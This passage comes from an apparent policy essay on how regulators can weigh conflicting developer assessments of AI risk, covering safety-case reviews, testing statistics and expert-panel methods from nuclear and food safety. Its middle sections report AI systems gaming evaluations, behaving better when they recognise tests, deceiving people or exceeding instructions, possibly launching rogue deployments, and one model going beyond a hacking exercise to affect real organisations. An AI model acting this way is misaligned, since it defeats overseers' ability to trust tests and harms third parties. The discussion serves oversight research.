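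The reviewers weighed the tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Goldman uses the same kind of ratio to weigh expert opinions. They considered whether the tasks measured the right ability, whether the model really did badly at them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

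Barrett and colleagues reported no numbers for this step, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did the work found it a useful discipline but said its outputs were not directly useful. This method probably won't give an assessor one well-founded figure to replace 1% and 10%. It is much better at showing which premise a developer has failed to support.

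The review found important gaps, which the reviewers attributed to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. It did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers also applied the standards for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had ever used the safety case to make one.

Time is another difficulty. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 at scale eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, so a three-month review of the older model would have finished after its successor was on the market. Barrett and colleagues suggest that closer contact with the developer might save some of that time. They spent much of their effort reconstructing material that DeepMind had not published, such as a description of the system and the ways it could cause harm. If they had been able to contact DeepMind quickly, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

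### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the reasons

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has repeatedly examined Anthropic's risk reports with the developer's help. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. It saw unredacted drafts, asked for further evidence and agreed with the conclusion. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. It also thought Anthropic was too vague about the kinds of task on which the model could not hide its reasoning. Anthropic revised its report several times during the process, and METR revised its review.

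In March 2026 METR again agreed that the risk was very low, this time for Claude Opus 4.6, but had more doubts about the argument. It thought the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests and behaved better as a result. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed both versions.

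METR's May 2026 review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It then published a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

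METR and Anthropic gave much the same verdict in all three cases, so an assessor who compared only their verdicts would have seen nothing wrong. Only direct examination revealed the miscounted answer and the weak survey. The reviews also show that a poor argument can have a true conclusion, so an assessor who finds a flaw in A's safety case has not shown that B is right.

METR was confident in March partly because people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is poor evidence about rare harms but better evidence about ability, because many users would probably have noticed a dramatic new skill by then.

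Later in 2026 the verdicts themselves began to diverge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

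METR had unusually wide access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Another assessor who reads the published version therefore has to take METR's word for much of the evidence. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

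### One assessor and four companies

Reviewing one developer's report does not show how a rival would fare under the same examination. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to a comparison because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report on all four.

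METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

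METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the basis for this judgement. Where results were easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. It found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, and that the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language on hard problems, which makes it likely that monitoring their reasoning will work.

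The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on its earlier agreements. But METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this explicitly only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions.

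For a regulator weighing conflicting assessments from two developers, the most serious limit of the exercise is that METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It examined four rivals in the same month with the same questions, as such a regulator would want, but chose not to say which did better. A public body with legal powers could run the same exercise and publish the comparison, although companies might then be less forthcoming.

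### Whether more testing can settle the matter

If A and B disagree about the same model, the obvious remedy is to test it again. How much that helps depends partly on the computing budget, as the text limit in the UK institute's tests of Mythos Preview showed.

The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

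A model that completes a simulated attack in 10% of its runs has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in 10 runs and a 96% chance in 30. Developer A could run it once, see it fail and call it incapable, while Developer B runs it 30 times and calls it dangerous. They would disagree only about how many attempts an attacker can make. An assessor can avoid this confusion by asking both developers for success rates at several numbers of attempts.

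Small samples add further uncertainty. GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten runs on the UK institute's network attack, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Laboratories can also differ in their prompts, tools and rules for counting a success. Government institutes have begun to test the same model in joint exercises, partly to learn how much such choices matter. If three competent laboratories measured 30%, 40% and 50% on the same model, a ten-point gap between A and B would need little explanation.

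A more recent difficulty is that models cheat on tests. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the tests or broke their rules instead of solving the problem, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

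| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. So two developers could run the same tests, see the same attempts and publish figures that differ by a factor of more than twenty. An assessor with the transcripts can at least see that the difference comes from a scoring rule.

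METR was partly reassured because the cheating was fairly open and OpenAI had caught and reported incidents of its own, so METR thought the company would probably notice something worse. METR might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Developer A could therefore present a clean test record as evidence of safety, while Developer B could present the same record as a warning. METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot settle which interpretation is right, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

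The problem grows when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Suppose, for example, that a safe model passes a certain test 99% of the time, and a dangerous model passes it 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test. A pass is then about 10 times as likely from the safe model as from the dangerous one. Now suppose the dangerous model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does. It will pass 82% of the time, so a pass is only about 1.2 times as likely from the safe model. A failure remains strong evidence of danger, since the dangerous model is still 18 times as likely to fail.

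An incident at the UK AI Security Institute raised the opposite question of what to conclude when a model behaves badly because it thinks the situation is not real. In July 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access but without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to the AI Security Institute (2026), it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, though no real-world harm resulted.

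Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise for the institute and found that the model often reasoned that the people involved were simulated, but that its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes in a test that its victims are simulated could make the same mistake in real use.

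Anthropic and the institute each investigated the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test. If that account is accurate, two expert teams studied the same event and disagreed about its most important lesson.

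Testers could help to decide between these explanations by removing the signs of a test. The newer models should go on behaving well if training is the reason, but behave worse if the reason is awareness of being tested. The testers would need to know which signs the models respond to, and that may become harder to find out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) already describes the abilities most relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

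### When the assessor cannot get the model

All of this assumes the assessor has access to the model. Citing the *Financial Times*, the journalist Ross Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had not given the UK institute the model before its launch on 1 September, although similar US organisations had received it. It was the first Anthropic model the institute could not test before release. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, so the institute could not test a public version after the launch either.

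The model did receive some outside scrutiny. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved it. METR assessed the model's ability to do AI research, so its work could not replace the UK institute's hacking tests.

A refusal suggests that a developer has something to hide only if a developer with a safer model would have been more likely to agree. Later that month, the White House asked both companies not to share their newest models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them, Ross Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), citing *Politico*. A senior US official told *Politico* that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy may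 also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1, and the institute could conclude very little about that model from being excluded.

An assessor without access cannot give the developer's test results as much weight as results it has checked. The institute also depends on decisions made in another country. Therefore, the approach is most practical for a regulator that can require access by law, or whose government the developer cannot easily refuse.

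### Whether the assessor knows enough to judge

A sceptic will say that this approach is circular. To judge whether A's tests support A's conclusion, the assessor must know which tests are reliable, how models behave during training and how attackers work. A and B are experts because they have this knowledge. An assessor without it will judge badly and add a third, less reliable opinion. Goldman's worry about esoteric premises supports this objection.

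The objection is strong when the developers agree with each other, but much weaker when they conflict. Suppose each developer answers questions such as "is this model safe enough?" correctly 80% of the time, and the assessor, from its own reading, only 60%. Suppose also that all three make their mistakes independently, and that at the outset the model is as likely to be safe as not. If both developers call the model safe and the assessor disagrees, the odds that it is safe are:

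(80/20) × (80/20) × (40/60) ≈ 10.7 to 1

This is a probability of about 91%, so the assessor should mostly trust the developers. But if A calls the model safe and B calls it unsafe, their opinions cancel out. The assessor's own reading, even if they are a mediocre judge, then raises the probability of the verdict it supports from 50% to 60%.

The calculation holds only if the assessor does better than chance and its errors are independent of A's and B's. An assessment that only reflects which company writes more persuasively adds no information. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers identify the risks and weigh the evidence themselves before reading the developer's assessment, so that it does not influence them. An assessor could also record its judgements and later check how many were right.

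The expertise needed also varies from step to step. An assessor needs no special knowledge of AI to notice that a company has left "severe harm" undefined or counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Some of the people who reviewed DeepMind's case had never worked on safety cases before, though the team included specialists in safety engineering, machine learning and the testing of AI models. Specialist knowledge matters most in judging whether a test result will carry over to real use, which is also where A and B are most likely to disagree. An assessor without that knowledge can still narrow the dispute to this step and then ask specialists a much more precise question.

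## The case for putting the dispute to a panel

Once an assessor has narrowed a dispute to a precise technical question, it can put that question to a panel of independent specialists. A panel can question developers A and B together and ask A to answer B's reasons. It can separate their disagreements about facts from those about acceptable risk, and leave the question of acceptable risk to the regulator. It can also report how widely informed opinion varies. When A estimates a 1% risk of serious harm and B estimates 10%, a regulator will want to know whether most other specialists' estimates would fall between 2% and 8%, or range from 0.1% to 40%.

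### Two earthquake studies

The closest precedent is from nuclear safety, where a dispute between two competent teams led the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to write a procedure in 1997. In 1982 the US Geological Survey had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, to assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. The commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at all 69 operating plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. It also recommended that the industry do its own study, and a group of utilities funded one by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) that covered 56 of the same sites.

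Both teams published in 1989. For each site, they estimated how often per year ground shaking would exceed a given level. According to the National Research Council, which reviewed the committee's later work, the two studies ranked the sites in about the same order of danger. But Livermore's estimates were consistently higher, and the two sets of mean estimates differed by orders of magnitude. The reviewers noted that competent scientists had reached these answers from the same or similar data.

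The medians were closer than the means. When estimates span several powers of ten, the highest ones largely determine the mean. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, roughly twenty times the estimate that four of the five gave.

### Where the gap came from

A 1987 comparison found three technical reasons why the results differed. The teams had set different minimum sizes for the earthquakes they counted and used different models of how shaking spreads, and only Livermore had corrected for local ground conditions. The comparison did not explain why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced the problem largely to how the laboratory had questioned its experts.

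Livermore had sent written questionnaires to 11 experts on earthquake frequency and 5 on ground motion. The experts did not meet in workshops, and the laboratory did not identify which expert gave which answer. EPRI had instead formed six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, given them a shared database and held workshops for them.

The frequency experts had to describe each region with a standard formula, in which N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more:

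log N = a − b × m

Livermore asked for a and b, and for the uncertainty in each, without accounting for the link between them. Suppose an expert's best guess is a = 3 and b = 1, which means one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years and one of magnitude 7 or more every 10,000 years. If the expert also considers a = 3.5 and b = 0.8 each possible, and the analyst combines them, earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more become about 80 times as frequent. But this combination also implies two earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more every year, which local records would rule out. If b is 0.8 and the rate at magnitude 4 stays at one in ten years, a must be 2.2, and earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more are only 4 times as frequent as in the best guess.

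In 1992 and 1993 Livermore interviewed its experts again, showing them the earthquake records and asking directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. Their preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty fell sharply. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* reports that the new answers, together with revised ground-motion estimates, cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 at a moderately strong level of shaking.

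The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) describes another cause. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts had given estimates well outside the range of the other four, which strongly affected the mean. The guidelines also say that Livermore's mean estimates stayed systematically higher than EPRI's for events with a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, which usually contribute most to the risk at a nuclear plant. The National Research Council considered the remaining differences small enough for the agreement to be satisfactory.

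Most of the dispute therefore came from how one team asked its questions. An assessor comparing A's 1% with B's 10% should find out what each company asked its staff. A company could make a similar mistake by asking separately how many people will try to misuse a model and how often each will succeed, since a model that is easy to misuse probably attracts more attempts.

### The procedure of 1997

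Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that seismic hazard studies differ mainly because of their procedures rather than their science. Their committee's sponsors had first wanted it to reconcile two such studies, but it soon decided to write a better procedure instead.

Their procedure gives experts distinct roles. A proponent argues for one technical position, while an evaluator judges how credible each position is. A resource expert supplies knowledge of a particular body of data. An integrator combines the results and takes responsibility for them. In a dispute between A and B, each company's staff would naturally be proponents and resource experts, and outsiders would be the evaluators.

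The committee described four levels of study, so that a minor question need not go to a full panel.

| Level | What the integrator does | How it might apply to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews the literature and weighs the competing models | Read both safety assessments and the published tests |
| 2 | Also contacts proponents and resource experts | Question the testers at each company |
| 3 | Brings them together to debate | Hold workshops where A's and B's testers challenge each other |
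| 4 | Organises a panel of evaluators and combines their judgements | Have outside specialists question both companies and give their own probabilities |

At level 4, each evaluator first gives their own probabilities, then estimates what the wider community of specialists would say if it had seen the same evidence and taken part in the same discussions. The second answer matters more because the committee wanted to represent informed opinion as a whole rather than the views of a few panel members.

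Budnitz and colleagues did not expect the experts to agree on the science, but thought they were much more likely to agree on how to describe the range of opinion. In their trial workshops, the experts disagreed about which single ground-motion model to use, but chose remarkably similar weights when they could divide their confidence among several. One participant said it was "astonishing how much everyone now agrees".

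The committee also had a rule for cases where one expert's estimate dominates the average. Suppose four members of an AI panel put a risk at 2% and the fifth puts it at 60%. Equal weights give an average of 13.6%. If only one specialist in a hundred would share the fifth member's position, the integrator can give it a weight of 1/100, and the average falls to about 2.6%, below a legal limit of 5%.

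Such a rule could silence the one person who has noticed a real danger. The committee's definition of an outlier offers some protection, because it covers only a member who differs greatly from the rest and cannot support the view with sound data or reasoning. A panel member with a transcript of a successful attack would not meet that definition. But the integrator and the other members decide what counts as sound, and if they share a blind spot, they may dismiss a good argument.

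In later guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". This emphasizes whether a view can be defended more than how many people hold it. It suits AI better, because specialists may have barely studied a new kind of risk when the regulator has to decide.

### A court for scientific facts

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more adversarial design, which became known as the science court. A US government task force worked out a procedure for it in 1976. Each side's case manager lists the factual claims that the side considers important, and the other side accepts or challenges each one. A mediator tries to narrow the challenged claims. The two sides then argue about the rest, with cross-examination, before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel publishes its findings of fact and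 makes no policy recommendations.

The exchange of claims would be useful even without a court. A might claim that its safeguard withstood 500 hours of expert attack, and B might accept this but deny that the attackers were as skilled as real criminals. The regulator would then know that more hours of the same testing would not settle their disagreement.

No government has adopted the science court as a regular institution, and an attempt in Minnesota shows one reason. In the late 1970s, Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court to examine the health and safety risks of a high-voltage power line that farmers were resisting. The farmers also wanted to debate whether the line was needed, and the parties never agreed on terms. Critics of the idea doubted that facts and values could be separated as cleanly as a science court requires.

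The choice of question can also favour one side. A court that asked only whether GPT-5.5 could build a complete attack without human help would not hear how the model could assist a skilled attacker. A regulator that uses this design should therefore let both developers propose questions.

### Anonymous rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s. Experts give their estimates and reasons anonymously instead of arguing face to face, read a summary of what the others said, and may then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous scientist or a forceful speaker to sway the group. But it also prevents experts from cross-examining each other, so a weak argument may survive several rounds.

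*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, carried out in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 types of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 if companies and governments carried on as before. Assuming practical and affordable countermeasures, they still put it above 10% for five and above 5% for all 24.

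| Type of risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practice | With practical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive pressure between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are averages, and the average of a large group can be precise even when its members disagree widely. For dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This measures the uncertainty in the average, not how much the experts disagreed. If 70 experts split evenly between answers of 1% and 42%, their average would be 21.5% and the interval would be almost the same. The experts agreed more about extreme cases. They reached consensus on 81% of the cases where they rated a group as extremely vulnerable to a risk, but on only 14% of the cases they rated moderate. Consensus meant that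 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale.

The definition of catastrophe was also very broad. A loss of $100 billion is far more likely than a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. A regulator could not use these figures to decide between A and B, whose estimates concern one model and one definition of harm. But it could run the same procedure on that narrower question and publish the individual answers as well as the average.

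### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Delphi studies usually count every participant equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Besides the questions of real interest, each expert answers calibration questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each one, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

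If the expert's probabilities are sound, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low values, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high values. Call these expected shares p and the observed shares s. Cooke measures the mismatch over n questions as:

D = 2n × sum of s × ln(s ÷ p)

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. Cooke approximates it using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that nobody can do well just by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

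Suppose testers from A and B each answer 20 calibration questions, and A's tester gives narrower ranges.

| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | | |
| A's tester | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 | 2 | 2% |
| B's tester | 1 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 98% |

A's tester was surprised eight times out of 20 instead of twice, and the narrow ranges do not compensate for this. If the assessor averaged A's 1% and B's 10% with these weights, the combined risk would be about 9.9%. If the testers' results were swapped, it would be about 1.1%. In practice the method also sets a minimum calibration score, and an expert who falls below it gets no weight.

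Weights chosen to fit one set of questions may do worse on others. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) tested this on 33 studies carried out since 2006, using some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, the weighted combination beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. An earlier check by Robert Clemen, on 14 studies, found no significant advantage. About seven in ten of the experts in the 33 studies had calibration scores below 5%, a level at which statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis. So an expert's confidence is often a poor guide, and equal weighting gives overconfident experts as much influence as everyone else.

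A regulator could write calibration questions about AI fairly easily. Before it runs its own tests, it could ask specialists how many of 200 attempts to defeat a safeguard will succeed, or how a model will score on a new set of hacking tasks. It is harder to know whether specialists who answer such questions well also judge the risk of rare harms well.

### A legal duty to explain disagreement

All of these designs depend on someone deciding to convene a panel. EU food law instead obliges public bodies to deal with certain disagreements themselves. Under Article 30 of Regulation 178/2002, the European Food Safety Authority must watch for conflicts between its opinions and those of bodies doing similar work. If it finds a possible conflict, it must contact the other body to share information and identify the points in dispute. If a serious scientific disagreement remains with another EU agency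 or a national authority, the two must work together either to resolve it or to publish a joint document explaining the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data.

One example is the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and can linings. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority lowered its safe daily intake from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. It relied mainly on a mouse study in which the chemical increased the number of one type of immune cell. The European Medicines Agency and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed, and the German institute proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than the food authority's.

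The three bodies did not reach agreement, but the food authority published a joint document with each of its critics. A main point of dispute was whether a change in immune cells should count as a sign of harm when nobody had shown that it leads to disease. Knowing this is much more useful to a decision-maker than having two numbers a thousandfold apart. In December 2024 the European Commission banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food.

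The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows what can happen without such a duty. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the food authority concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. The cancer agency is neither an EU body nor a national one, so Article 30 did not oblige the two to write a joint document. They exchanged letters, and the public argument continued for years.

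That conflict came partly from differences in their methods. The cancer agency used publicly available studies and considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate. The food authority assessed the active ingredient and also used unpublished company studies. A joint document could have set out these differences at the start.

Article 30 binds public bodies, so a similar rule for AI would cover a conflict between, say, the EU AI Office and a national authority. To cover A and B, the law would have to extend the duty to companies. Companies might object that a joint document would expose trade secrets, but a regulator could publish a summary and keep the full version confidential.

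### Whether discussion brings experts together

Discussion helped the earthquake experts because much of their disagreement was unintended. Experiments on AI risk have been less encouraging. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) debated threats to humanity for several months. The two groups hardly converged. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

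The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, which it called an adversarial collaboration. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, read background material, questioned each other and looked for events that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030, but the answer to even the best of these would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

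The exercise did show where the two groups disagreed. The sceptics expected gradual change and a resilient society, while the worried group expected sudden shifts. The groups also disagreed partly about timing, since even the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI over a thousand years.

These participants were debating the whole future of AI, whereas A and B disagree about one model over a fixed period, and a panel could order new tests between meetings. The dispute between A and B may be closer to the earthquake case, depending on its source. If B thinks A's testers gave up too early, another week of testing could change minds. If B expects criminals to adapt much faster than A expects, the panel may have to report both views.

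### Whether track records identify the better judge

The tournament also tested participants' track records, since many of its short-term questions had answers by 2025. The institute found that the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Accuracy on the short-term questions was not clearly related to participants' estimates of long-term risk, so it gave no reason to prefer the worried or the sceptical side.

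Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had put the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists had put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists' forecast was closer, but a panel drawn from either group would have told a regulator that the event was very unlikely.

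Track records can also mislead when experts copy one another. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists who estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin, updates their estimate with some error and predicts the next toss, and all of them can see one another's past accuracy. In one version the scientists only rank each other, while in another they also adopt, to varying degrees, the opinions of the colleagues with the best records. Copying made the community less accurate on average and worse at recognising its real experts, because the scientists settled too early on the views of a few people.

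The model is very simple, and real specialists exchange evidence as well as conclusions. Still, it suggests the easy precaution of collecting every panel member's estimate before showing the panel anyone's scores or opinions.

### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and helps it develop methods for testing them.

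The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, which it can send to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, but only the Commission can then restrict the model.

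If A and B disagreed about the same model, the panel could obtain evidence that neither had published. But the Act has no counterpart to Article 30, so the developers need not explain their disagreement jointly. The panel also uses an alert to notify the AI Office of a suspected risk, not to set out the range of defensible views. The AI Office could fill this gap by asking the panel for an opinion that records the majority and minority positions and the evidence for each.

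### Speed, selection and false consensus

Panels are slow. A study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, took ten experts about two and a half years. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, later panels on the same site finished in about a year each by using only four or five experts, fixed schedules and narrower questions. Even a year is far longer than the eleven weeks between OpenAI's launches of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

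A full panel can't decide individual releases at that pace, but it can work on questions that come up with every model, such as how much a clean test record proves when models can recognise tests. For a single release, an assessor could use something like the committee's level 2, with one integrator questioning both developers over a few days. A standing panel would also save the time of finding members and checking their ties to developers.

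The choice of panel members can largely determine the answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A panel of typical academics would lean towards agreement, while one split equally between academics and safety researchers would average 2.42 and lean towards disagreement. The exact figures are uncertain because the survey included only about ten safety researchers, many of them from one fellowship programme.

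The experts also differed in what they knew. Field found that 63% of them had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about practical machine learning. Neither group alone would make a good panel on whether a model might resist control. A regulator should choose members for the knowledge the question requires, publish its reasons and show how the result would change if any one group were left out.

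False consensus is hard to detect. Panel members may give way because they are tired or because a senior colleague has spoken, and the report then understates the uncertainty. For this reason, Budnitz and colleagues warned against forcing agreement. They also warned that people can seem to disagree only because they use words differently.

Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, seek agreement through discussion rather than by voting. Where they cannot agree, they use standard terms for levels of likelihood and may describe alternative interpretations. Bommasani (2025), who describes this process in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, knew of no established process of this kind for AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, start one.

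A panel on the dispute between A and B could publish each member's probability before and after discussion, with the reasons for any change. If several members moved from 8% to 2% after A showed them a new test, the regulator could examine that test. If they moved without new evidence, the regulator should give their agreement less weight.

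## The case for deferring to the developer or to the regulator's own experts

When there is no time for a panel, an assessor can adopt the judgement of someone who already knows the system well. Deference means accepting a conclusion because of who reached it, without deciding the question again. Most patients defer to a pharmacist about drug interactions, and would probably do worse working out the answer themselves.

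A regulator can defer to each developer about that developer's own model, or follow its own technical staff when developers disagree. If a company challenges the decision, a court can defer to the regulator's scientific findings rather than judge the science itself.

### Who knows most, and who should decide

Developers usually know the most about their own models because they hold the training records and usage logs. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. Developers also run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal to the developer.

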